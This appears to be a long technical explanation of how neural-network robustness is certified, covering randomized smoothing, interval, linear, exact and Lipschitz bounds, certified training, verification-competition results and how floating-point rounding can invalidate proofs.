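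### A guarantee for the average input

Zargarbashi and colleagues aim to reduce the computation that randomized smoothing requires. Their guarantee still covers the worst-case change to an input but allows a small share of errors over many inputs. In their ImageNet tests, the standard method runs the network on 2,000 noisy copies of each image, using 50 to choose the label and 1,950 to certify it. They replace the 1,950 with a single noisy copy and approve the label if the network's score for it on that copy exceeds a threshold.

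The defender sets the threshold using a few hundred unlabelled calibration images from the same source as future inputs. A false approval happens when the quick check approves an image whose label an attacker has changed, which is possible only if the original image would have failed the full certificate. The defender therefore runs the full certificate on each calibration image and chooses the lowest threshold at which few images fail the certificate but pass the quick check.

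How few depends on the promised rate α, the attacker's radius r and the standard deviation σ of the noise. An attacker can raise the chance that an image passes, so the limit must be stricter than α. It is

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)-r/\sigma\big).$$

For a promise of 5%, a radius of 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the limit is 2.7%. The method adds one to both the number of failures and the number of images to allow for the unseen input. With 400 calibration images, the test therefore passes only if at most nine fail the certificate.

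The table gives the ImageNet results at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14. In the last column, the system runs the full certificate whenever the quick check fails.

| | Full certificate | Quick check | Quick check, then full certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network runs for certification | 1,950 | 1 | 779 on average |
| Network runs including the label | 2,000 | 51 | 829 on average |
| Inputs certified | 70.06% | 56.11% | 72.35% |
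| Measured error rate | – | 2.29% | 2.29% |

The combined method certifies 2.29 percentage points more inputs than the full certificate, which is exactly the combined method's error rate. The measured errors therefore seem to be approved inputs that the full certificate would not certify, and some of them may be robust. The error rate is a share of all inputs rather than approved inputs. Among approved inputs, it is 2.29/56.11, or about one in 25. If the quick check approved only 10% of inputs, a 5% limit on the error rate would allow half of its approvals to be false.

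A system can meet a limit on its average error rate even if its errors are concentrated in one group. If 5% of users belonged to one group and the system falsely approved every attacked input from that group, it would still meet a 5% limit as long as it made no errors for anyone else. Zargarbashi and colleagues state that their guarantee does not apply to any particular input, class or subpopulation. In their CIFAR-10 tests at a radius of 0.12, false approvals made up about 6% of all approvals, but 12% for cats and deer and 4% for ships. The error rate was also higher among images that had barely passed, at 10% to 11% in one band of scores compared with 0.1% in the top tenth.

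The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a threshold that is too low. In one ImageNet test, the error rate was 5.79% against a limit of 5%. Randomized smoothing can also err, but its probability of error comes from sampling the noise and is small for every input, including inputs an attacker chooses.

The proof holds for any change the attacker makes within the radius, but only if the original inputs follow the same distribution as the calibration images. The content troll breaks this condition by choosing originals that are likely to go undetected. Zargarbashi and colleagues therefore suggest the method for tasks that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate.

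A defender can protect known groups by setting a separate threshold for each, but this takes more data. At a radius of 0.14, the method approves nothing with fewer than 36 calibration images, so separate thresholds for ImageNet's thousand categories would need at least 36,000 images. Each threshold would still control only the average within its category, so an attacker could look for the weakest images there.

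## How a guarantee is proved

A verifier is a program that tries to produce a certificate. Given a network, an input and a perturbation set, it returns "robust", "not robust" (with an adversarial example as evidence) or "unknown".

### Sound, complete and "unknown"

A verifier is sound if every input it reports as robust is robust, and complete if it reports every robust input as robust. Neither property is enough alone, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "robust" is complete. Soundness matters more for security because an unsound verifier may certify an input that an attacker can exploit, while an incomplete one leaves some robust inputs without a certificate.

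A verifier can return "unknown" for two reasons. If a fast verifier's lower bound on the margin is negative, the smallest margin may still be positive, so the verifier can't decide. A complete verifier would always decide eventually, but it may run out of time. In both cases the input has no certificate, and a cautious defender treats it as unprotected.

Some verifiers also use random sampling. Li and colleagues call such a verifier probabilistic if its chance of wrongly certifying any given non-robust input is at most a small value, such as 0.1%. They knew of no method that was both probabilistic and complete.

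A verifier usually checks one radius at a time. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on one family of certified networks, notes that repeated runs of a complete verifier can find the largest radius at which an input is robust. Each run halves the remaining range by testing its midpoint, so ten runs narrow it by a factor of about a thousand.

### Interval bounds

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show how the main methods differ. Each hidden unit applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. The hidden units and the margin m are

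$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad m=h_1+h_2-1.7.$$

The label is right as long as the margin m is positive. At the input (1, 0), both hidden units equal 1 and the margin is 0.3. The attacker may change each coordinate by up to 0.1.

Interval bound propagation calculates the lowest and highest value that each number in the network can take, one layer at a time.

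| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| x₂ | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| h₁ | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| h₂ | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| m | −0.1 | 0.7 |

The lowest margin is −0.1, so the verdict is "unknown". The bound is too pessimistic because it combines two values that can't occur together. The first hidden unit falls to 0.8 only if x₂ is 0.1, and the second only if x₂ is −0.1. Intervals don't record that both units depend on the same x₂.

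This method is sound and takes little more computation than running the network twice. But each layer adds the same kind of slack, and in a deep network trained in the ordinary way, the final intervals are usually too wide to prove anything.

### Linear bounds

A better method keeps a formula for each unit in terms of the inputs. In the example, x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ are both at least 0.8 throughout the perturbation set, so neither ReLU changes its input. The x₂ terms cancel when the hidden units are added, giving (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂) = 2x₁, so the margin is 2x₁ − 1.7. Its lowest value, at x₁ = 0.9, is 0.1. This is the true minimum, and because it is positive, the network is robust.

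The method is exact here only because neither ReLU switches between zero and its positive part. Suppose a second network has the same hidden units but its margin is 0.25 − h₁ − h₂, and the attacker starts from (0, 0) with the same budget of 0.1 per input. Each ReLU now receives a number z between −0.2 and 0.2, which may have either sign. The verifier replaces the bent graph of the ReLU with a straight line that lies on or above it over this range:

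$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\le\frac{z+0.2}{2}.$$

Adding the two lines gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 0.2, which is at most 0.3, so the margin is at least −0.05. Interval bounds give a lower bound of −0.15. The true minimum is 0.05, so this network is also robust, but neither method can prove it.

The verifier also needs a line below a ReLU when a later layer adds the unit's output to the margin instead of subtracting it. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is valid, and some verifiers adjust the slopes to make the final bound as tight as they can. Other methods bound several units jointly or use semidefinite programming, a more elaborate kind of optimization. Li and colleagues rank these methods as tighter than ordinary linear bounds, but they are slower and had not scaled to networks as large.

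### Exact methods

An exact verifier removes the remaining error by considering each ReLU's two cases separately. A ReLU outputs its input when it is on and zero when it is off. Within one combination of cases, the network is linear, so a solver can find the lowest margin exactly.

With n units there may be 2ⁿ combinations, but branch and bound avoids checking most of them. It splits one unit at a time and calculates a cheap bound for each half. If the bound already proves that half safe, no further splitting is needed there. For the second network, it works as follows:

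1. Suppose the first unit is off, so h₁ = 0. The linear bound on h₂ is at most 0.2, so the margin is at least 0.05. This half is finished.
2. Suppose the first unit is on, so h₁ = x₁ − x₂. The linear bound on the sum is still 0.3, so the verifier splits the second unit too.
3. If both units are on, the sum is 2x₁, which is at most 0.2.
4. If only the first is on, the sum is x₁ − x₂, which is also at most 0.2.

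The margin is therefore at least 0.05 in every case, and the proof needed three final cases instead of four. The saving can be much larger in large networks. The networks for aircraft collision avoidance have 300 ReLUs each, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ on/off combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Most of these never arise, because many units stay on or stay off throughout the region being checked.

Integer programming, which Tjeng and colleagues used, expresses the same choice as a variable a that must be 0 or 1. For a ReLU whose input z lies between −0.2 and 0.2, the output h satisfies

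$$h\ge 0,\quad h\ge z,\quad h\le 0.2\,a,\quad h\le z+0.2\,(1-a).$$

If a is 1, these constraints force h = z, and if a is 0, they force h = 0. If a can be any number between 0 and 1, the largest possible h is (z + 0.2)/2, the same line as before. Linear bounds can therefore be seen as a relaxation of the exact problem in which a need not be 0 or 1.

A third group of exact methods is based on satisfiability solvers, programs that look for an assignment of true and false values that satisfies a logical formula. These methods treat each on/off choice as a logical variable. When a combination of choices leads to a contradiction, the solver adds a rule that keeps it from trying that combination again.

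### What NP-completeness implies

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is a class of problems for which a proposed solution is easy to check. An adversarial example, for instance, can be checked by running the network on it. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and a fast method for any one would give a fast method for every problem in the class.

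Exact verification is hard because a small network can encode a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The task is to satisfy a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c" by choosing true or false for each letter. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 when this condition fails and 0 when it holds. A network can add up one such unit for each condition, and the total is zero only if the choices solve the puzzle. Other units rule out inputs between 0 and 1. A verifier that could always determine quickly whether the total can reach zero could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

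Most computer scientists believe that there is no fast method for solving NP-complete problems. If they are right, no exact verifier can be fast on every network. Li and colleagues cite the stronger result that, under the same assumption, no method that is always fast can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the true radius.

But these results concern the hardest possible networks to verify. A network trained to recognize digits may be much easier to verify than one built to encode a puzzle, and a designer can choose a network that is easy to verify. The theorem also implies that finding an adversarial example is just as hard in the worst case, but this has not protected real networks from attack.

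An adversarial example is quick to check, but nobody knows of a similarly short proof of robustness for networks in general, and a branch-and-bound proof may have millions of cases.

### Lipschitz bounds

Another kind of proof uses Lipschitz constants, as do the certified detectors described earlier. A layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which the layer can multiply the distance between two inputs. The product of all the layers' constants is an upper bound on the constant of the whole network.

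In the first example, moving the input by (a, b) changes the numbers entering the ReLUs by (a − b, a + b). The ℓ2 length of that change is √(2a² + 2b²), which is √2 times the length of the original move. The ReLUs never increase a distance. The last layer adds two numbers, and this can also multiply a change by at most √2. The product is √2 × √2 = 2. Since the margin at the centre is 0.3 and can fall by at most 2 for each unit of distance, the network is robust within an ℓ2 radius of

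$$\frac{0.3}{2}=0.15.$$

This happens to be the exact answer, because the margin reaches zero at (0.85, 0). It also covers the whole square from the earlier methods, since the square's corners are only 0.141 from the centre.

For ordinary networks, the product of the layers' constants is usually far larger than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer doubles its first number and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they return the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1, but the product of their separate constants is 4. With ten such pairs the product is about a million, and the certified radius is about a million times too small. Szegedy and colleagues found very large products when they first calculated them for image classifiers in 2013.

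Brau and colleagues describe how designers avoid this problem by building networks in which no layer increases the distance between two inputs. A layer that only rotates its input has this property, and the first layer of the small network would be a rotation if its outputs were divided by √2. In such a network, a change of length r in the input changes the list of scores by at most r. The worst change lowers the highest score and raises the second-highest by the same amount, which narrows the gap between them by √2 r. The certified ℓ2 radius is therefore the gap divided by √2, so a gap of 0.3 certifies a radius of 0.21.

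The designer must still train the network to produce large gaps, because a known constant alone does not make the radius useful. After training, a single run of the network gives both the label and the certificate. The approach can't be applied directly to transformers, the networks behind modern language models, because their standard attention layers have no Lipschitz constant that holds for every input.

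### Training a network to be provable

Interval bounds also become more useful if the network is trained with them in mind. In certified training, the loss depends on the worst margin that the verifier can't rule out. With two categories, the cross-entropy loss for a margin m is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and for the first small network it takes these values:

| Margin used | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| At the unaltered input | 0.3 | 0.554 |
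| True worst case | 0.1 | 0.644 |
| Interval bound | −0.1 | 0.744 |

Adversarial training lowers the loss at the worst point an attack can find, which is at most 0.644. Certified training lowers the interval loss, which is 0.744. Unlike the loss an attack finds, the interval loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss W, so if it is small, W must be small too.

Training can tighten the interval bound without changing the network's answers. If both hidden units were ReLU(x₁), the margin would still be 2x₁ − 1.7 everywhere in the perturbation set, but the interval bound would be 0.1, the true minimum, because there would be no x₂ terms to cancel. Certified training favours weights of this kind, but they restrict what the network can learn and usually reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs.

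If training starts at the full radius, the intervals are so wide that the network may learn nothing useful. The original method therefore began with the ordinary loss and a radius near zero, then gradually increased both the radius and the weight of the interval loss over hundreds of passes through the data.

Training with linear bounds has consistently produced worse networks than training with intervals, even though linear bounds are tighter. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites one explanation, which is that tighter bounds can jump abruptly when the weights change slightly, so gradient-based training has trouble improving them.

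The best recent methods combine adversarial and certified training. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses. SABR runs an attack, then calculates intervals for a small box around the point it found rather than for the whole perturbation set. Melis and colleagues train their network partly to match the scores of an adversarially trained "teacher". None of these losses is a true upper bound on the worst-case loss, but this does not affect the soundness of the final guarantee, because a separate verifier checks the finished network.

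It is less clear how much these methods have improved on one another. Each has settings that trade accuracy on unaltered inputs for certified accuracy, and most papers reported only one setting. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned each method across the full range of this trade-off. Many older methods did better than their papers had reported, and recent progress was smaller than claimed, especially at larger radii. SABR tended to be best when the priority was accuracy on unaltered inputs, and MTL-IBP when the priority was certified accuracy.

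### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies described earlier, needs only the network's output labels, unlike the methods so far, which examine its layers. The base classifier, which labels the noisy copies, can be of any kind. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the base classifier would give most often under the noise. The noise in each pixel follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

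Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move the image without changing the result of this vote. If the winning label has a share p of the votes, and p is above one half, the result is certain to stay the same for every change with an ℓ2 length below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

This is the same formula as for brightness changes, but here it covers changes in every direction. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

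Suppose the winning label is "truck" and the attacker adds a change δ to the image. The noisy copies of the altered image follow the same bell curve as before, but with its centre moved by δ. We know only that the base classifier labels 90% of the original's noisy copies "truck", so the proof has to allow for the worst classifier that fits this fact. That classifier gives another label to the 10% of copies whose relative frequency the shift increases most, which are the ones furthest in the direction of δ. Its boundary is therefore flat, at right angles to δ and 1.28σ from the original image, and it labels everything on the original image's side "truck".

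For this classifier, the share of votes for "truck" after the change is

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

A change of length 0.3 reduces the share from 90% to about 75%. A change of length 0.64 moves the centre of the bell curve onto the boundary and reduces the share to one half. No other classifier with the same share of votes can do worse, so the label is safe up to that distance. The worst classifier fails beyond it, so no one can prove a larger radius from p alone. Earlier proofs for the same method, including the first, by Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues, gave smaller radii.

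Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it by sampling:

1. Run the base classifier on a small batch of noisy copies, and note the most common label.
2. Run it on a much larger, fresh batch, and count how often that label appears.
3. From the count, calculate a lower bound on p that is wrong with probability at most 0.001.
4. If the bound is above one half, use it in place of p in the formula. Otherwise, refuse to answer.

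The second batch has to be fresh because a label may win the first vote partly by chance, and counting the same copies again would then overstate how often the classifier returns it. If 90,000 of 100,000 copies get the winning label, the lower bound on p is about 0.897 and the radius falls only from 0.64 to 0.63. With 900 of 1,000, the radius falls to just over 0.55.

Sampling also limits the certified radius. Suppose all n copies get the same label. If the true share were p, this would happen with probability pⁿ, so the lower bound is the value of p at which pⁿ = 0.001. For 100,000 copies, this bound is 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8. The largest radius that can be certified with that many copies is therefore about 3.8σ, or 1.9 when σ = 0.5.

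| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

Ten times as much computation adds only about half of σ to the largest radius that can be guaranteed. Raising σ increases the radius with less computation, but it makes the noisy copies harder to recognize. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet tests, the smoothed classifier was right on 67% of unaltered images with σ = 0.25, 57% with σ = 0.5 and 44% with σ = 1.

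The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the base network. The base network may mislabel the original image, or an attacker may fool it with an invisible change, even when the smoothed classifier's vote stays the same. A company that certifies the vote but runs the base network once per image to save money has no guarantee.

Each certificate also has a small chance of being wrong. At a failure probability of 0.001, a defender who certifies 10,000 images should expect up to ten of the lower bounds on p to be too high. Not all of the certificates based on those bounds will be false, because an image may be robust anyway.

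### What each method proves, and at what cost

| Method | Verdict | Usual norm | Networks it suits | Cost for one input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | Certain, but often "unknown" | ℓ∞ | Most kinds, after certified training | About two runs |
| Linear bounds | Certain, less often "unknown" | ℓ∞, also ℓ1 and ℓ2 | Mainly ReLU networks, with extensions to others | Many runs, more for wider layers |
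| Exact methods | Certain, and decisive if time allows | ℓ∞ | Mainly small or medium ReLU networks | Exponential in the worst case |
| Lipschitz bounds | Certain, but often a small radius | ℓ2, sometimes ℓ∞ | Networks with specially designed layers | One run |
| Randomized smoothing | Holds with high probability, for the vote | ℓ2 | Any | Thousands of runs |

Li and colleagues report that, for a network of l layers with w units each, a single run takes about lw² steps, interval bounds take the same up to a constant factor, and linear bounds take about lw³. With 1,000 units per layer, linear bounds therefore take roughly as much computation as a thousand runs, much less than the 100,000 runs in the smoothing example. Smoothing nevertheless scaled to ImageNet first. Each sample takes one ordinary run, and the proof does not get looser as the network gets deeper.

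These computational demands matter most for a system that has to certify inputs as they arrive. A researcher measuring certified accuracy on a thousand test images can wait several minutes for each, but a car reading road signs can't. Brau and colleagues argue that verification by solvers is too slow for such systems and that smoothing takes a lot of computation, which leaves networks with Lipschitz bounds as the option that needs the least. Faster approximations of the smoothing certificate also exist, though the one described earlier guarantees only an average error rate.

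Ranking the methods by radius alone would be misleading, because the radii are often measured in different norms. They also usually apply to different networks, since each method works best on networks trained for it.

### What verifiers could solve in 2025

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. At the seventh, held in Lisbon in July 2026, the organizers ran every tool themselves on standard hardware and compared the tools' speed and the size of the problems they could handle (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

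Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report results for seven verifiers and 25 sets of problems in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. A verifier earned 10 points for proving the property or finding a valid counterexample, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer.

The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. The α stands for the adjustable slopes of its linear bounds, and the β stands for a method that includes the on/off splits in the bounds without calling a slower solver. The table gives its results on some of the problem sets.

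| Task | Weights and other parameters per network | Input numbers | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
| Malware classification | 102,000–1.5 million | about 4,000 | 150 | 100% |
| Photographs, 100 categories (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 64.5% |
| Photographs, 200 categories (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 87.5% |
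| Small vision transformers (CIFAR-10) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62.5% |
| Photographs, 1,000 categories (ImageNet) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% |

The collision-avoidance problems from the study by Katz and colleagues show how much verifiers have improved. In that study, some proofs took days and others never finished. In 2025, α,β-CROWN and two other tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

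How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. The largest network had 138 million parameters but came with only 18 problems, and in some of them the attacker could change just one pixel. The small transformers, with fewer than 80,000 parameters, were much harder to verify, even though their designers had already reduced the number of layers and the attacker could change each pixel by only 1/255.

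These percentages are not certified accuracies. To make the problems difficult, the organizers had removed images that a simple linear bound could already certify from several image tasks, and for the transformers they had also removed images on which PGD succeeded. The mix of problems can also raise a score. α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 problems in the main part of the competition, or 95%, but two fifths of those problems were about the tiny sentence classifiers.

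One set of problems consisted of 3-SAT puzzles encoded as networks, half of them with a solution and half without. Three tools gave the right answer for all 100, so even problems built from an NP-complete puzzle can be manageable at this size. Another tool, PyRAT, was better at finding counterexamples, which here are solutions to the puzzles, than at proving that none exist. It found solutions to all 50 puzzles that had one but proved only 9 of the other 50 unsolvable.

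Some tools also returned wrong verdicts, including false proofs and claimed counterexamples that were missing or invalid. The organizers counted these once with a strict test of whether a counterexample broke the property, and again with a tolerance of one millionth because different hardware rounds arithmetic differently.

| Tool | Wrong or unsupported answers, strict test | With the tolerance |
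|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |

SobolBox accounts for most of them, and its developer describes its positive verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". It samples the input region and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation, which is closer to a failed attack than to a proof.

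The other errors are more worrying because they came from tools meant to give proofs. The α,β-CROWN team designed a set of 50 problems with hidden counterexamples that PGD has trouble finding, so every claimed proof had to be wrong. CORA claimed 18 proofs and NeuralSAT claimed 12, and the competition awarded points for all 30 under the strict test. On CIFAR-100, NNV claimed proofs for 190 of 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples to 29 of the same 200. At least 19 properties therefore had both a claimed proof and a claimed counterexample. NNV came first on that task under the strict test and last with the tolerance. Its entry used several methods, including a probabilistic one for large networks, which may explain the conflict.

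A buyer who receives a certificate therefore has to trust the verifier as well as the mathematics behind it. Some researchers are developing verifiers that write each proof in a form a much simpler program can check. Kaulen and colleagues list this as a long-term goal for the competition, which already requires tools to supply a counterexample when they report a violation.

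## From a proof about a model to the security of a running system

A correct proof about a model may not apply to the deployed system. Most verifiers reason about a function on real numbers, which have unlimited precision, but the deployed program stores each number in a fixed number of bits and rounds after almost every operation. The buyer needs a guarantee that covers the program and the equipment and software around it.

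### Rounding and the order of addition

Machine-learning libraries usually store numbers in single precision, a 32-bit format that keeps 24 significant binary digits. Just above 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, this format can hold only even numbers. The calculation

$$2^{24}+1-2^{24}$$

therefore gives 0 in single precision, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴ before the subtraction. In double precision, a 64-bit format that keeps 53 digits, it gives 1.

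The result also depends on the order of the operations. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. One layer of a network may add up thousands of products, and a graphics processor splits such a sum among many units working in parallel. The order can depend on the processor, the software library and how many images the system handles at once, and on some machines it varies from run to run.

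Rounding can also break simple properties of a network's parts. In exact arithmetic, the SoftSign function, x/(1 + |x|), never falls as x rises. But *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that in single precision its value drops from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994 when x rises from 15 to about 15.000003.

Errors this small can invalidate a proof if the margin is small enough. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested the exact verifier of Tjeng and colleagues on an MNIST network and a CIFAR-10 network. They took images the verifier had declared robust and darkened each one until it was only just robust. They then used the verifier to find an altered version with almost no margin, and made random changes to it of up to 0.0000002 per pixel until rounding pushed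 the margin below zero.

Jia and Rinard tested 32 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, using five standard ways of computing the same network, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 of them, they found an adversarial example within the radius that the verifier had certified as safe. All five implementations failed on some images from both collections. The worst was a fast method with larger rounding errors, which failed on 7 of the MNIST images and 25 of the CIFAR-10 images.

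The darkened images were at the edge of the verified region by design. A verifier based on linear bounds, which usually underestimates the margin, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. In this test, underestimating the margin prevented the false certificates.

Certificates based on Lipschitz constants are also conservative, but not always enough to cover floating-point error. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched for false certificates from a formally verified certifier that computes in exact arithmetic. On three unaltered networks, false certificates existed only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual radii, from 0.141 to 0.3, the search refuted no certificate for a test image. On versions with maliciously altered weights, it refuted 24, 204 and 370 certificates at those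 usual radii, although each network had lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. A supplier could therefore hide behaviour that occurs in the running program but not in the function that a verifier checks.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier theoretically sound if its proofs are right about the function on real numbers, and practically sound if they are right about every output the deployed program can produce. Exact arithmetic in the verifier helps only with theoretical soundness, unless the deployed program also uses exact arithmetic.

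Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are practically sound if the verifier uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding as the program. If the program may add in any order, the bounds can miss a possible output. For example, a verifier that evaluates 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 from left to right gets an interval from 1 to 1, but a program that adds the 1 before subtracting gets 0 because of rounding. Sorting the numbers by size first does not solve the problem, and the researchers suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard, like exact verification.

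Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers on networks whose behaviour depended on how the arithmetic was done. One such network had an accuracy of 98.11% in one precision and 0.11% in the other, and every verifier missed the dependence on precision. Three networks depended on the order of addition. All eight verifiers detected this in the easiest network, four in the next and none in the hardest. Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes on the second network to luck, and conclude that none of the eight verifiers is practically sound.

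All the verifiers shared two failures, and the one on precision is more serious. The researchers ran eight combinations of hardware, software and batch size, and none used an order of operations that triggered the hardest network. A sound verifier should still have caught that network, because a different machine might use such an order.

### Making the arithmetic predictable

Jia and Rinard warn that rounding error can still invalidate a guarantee if one simply verifies a slightly larger radius than the one promised, say 0.1 for a promise of 0.09999. The effect of rounding depends on the network and can be much larger than the difference between those radii.

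A defender can instead fix the order of every operation so that the verifier can follow it. *TAO* (2025) notes that making a system's results exactly repeatable takes considerable engineering work and slows the system down.

Fixed-point arithmetic makes the order of addition irrelevant in a different way. It stores every number as a whole multiple of a fixed step, and whole numbers give the same total in any order as long as the running total stays within the format's range. With eight bits, four of them for the fraction, the format runs from −8 to 7.9375 in steps of 0.0625. If a program adds one more step to 7.9375, some hardware stays at 7.9375 and some jumps to −8. Hardware that stays at the limit makes the order matter again, because it computes 7 + 2 − 2 as 5.9375 but 7 − 2 + 2 as 7.

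The number of bits is not enough to describe the program. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) points out that "4-bit network" does not specify, among other things, how wide the running totals are, how the hardware rounds, or what happens when a number is too large to represent. For a fixed number of bits, using more of them for the fraction gives finer steps but a smaller range, which makes overflow more likely.

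Jia and Rinard suggest a compromise that works on ordinary hardware. If all weights and all signals between layers are multiples of 1/16, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of 1/256. As long as the hardware's total error is always below 1/512, rounding each result to the nearest multiple of 1/256 recovers the exact answer, whatever the order of addition.

Coarser numbers can reduce accuracy, and they do not make exact proofs easy. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) showed that verifying fixed-point networks can be PSPACE-hard, which most computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete. But Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, trace the extra difficulty to the earlier work's rules, which could refer to individual bits. They prove that the problem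 is NP-complete for ordinary rules made of linear inequalities, as it is with real numbers.

The program's code can also be verified directly, but general-purpose software verifiers are far from ready for networks of a useful size. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 problems, from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools were right on 11% and wrong on 3%, and they gave no verdict on the rest.

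### Certificates that allow for rounding

Murray keeps the Lipschitz certificate and adds an allowance for rounding. The usual check requires the margin to exceed Lε, where L limits how fast the margin can change and ε is the radius. No larger value of L would cover rounding, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The new check is

$$m(x) > L\varepsilon + E_{\text{centre}} + E_{\text{ball}}.$$

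Here m(x) is the margin the program computes, E_centre bounds the rounding error in that margin, and E_ball bounds the rounding error at every altered input within the radius. If L is 2 and ε is 0.3, a margin of 0.65 passes the usual check, which requires 0.60. It also passes the new check if both error bounds are 0.01, but not if both are 0.04.

The table gives the share of test inputs certified in single precision. In the last column, the defender also runs the network in double precision before release and measures some of the quantities used to set the allowances, instead of assuming their worst-case values.

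| Task | ℓ2 radius | Rounding ignored | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST (characters, 62 classes) | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
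| EMNIST (characters, 47 classes) | 0.3 | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The loss is small except on CIFAR-10. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input, while the permitted change in the margin grows with the radius. The CIFAR-10 inputs were about 207 times as long as the radius, compared with 35 times for the 62-class EMNIST network. Network size does not explain the larger loss, because the EMNIST network has the same design and lost only about one point.

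In double precision, the method lost no certificates when it accounted for rounding, so a defender who can tolerate the slower format can remove this problem. In half precision, a 16-bit format, the method certified nothing. This is a serious limitation because accelerators often use 16-bit or even 8-bit formats to save time and energy.

Murray's certificates take a few milliseconds each on a laptop, but they cover only simple networks made of fully connected layers. The theory does not yet cover activation functions that round, or the routines many processors use to merge several operations into one. A proof assistant has checked the mathematics, but not the program that issues the certificates. Most other tools do not account for rounding. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 verification competition, among the verifiers that assume real arithmetic throughout.

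### What surrounds the network

An attacker usually acts on something other than the numbers that enter the network. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) observes that much research studies attacks on a model alone, whereas a real attacker has to get through the whole system. This can make attacks harder, but it also means that a certificate for the model has to be translated into a claim about the system before it can support any conclusion about the system's security.

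Preprocessing is the simplest case. Many programs subtract an average from each pixel and divide the result by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, the division multiplies every change by four, so a certificate with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 at the network's input covers changes of at most 0.025 to each pixel of the picture the user uploads. Cropping, compression and resizing must also be accounted for, and for some of them no single multiplier converts one radius into the other.

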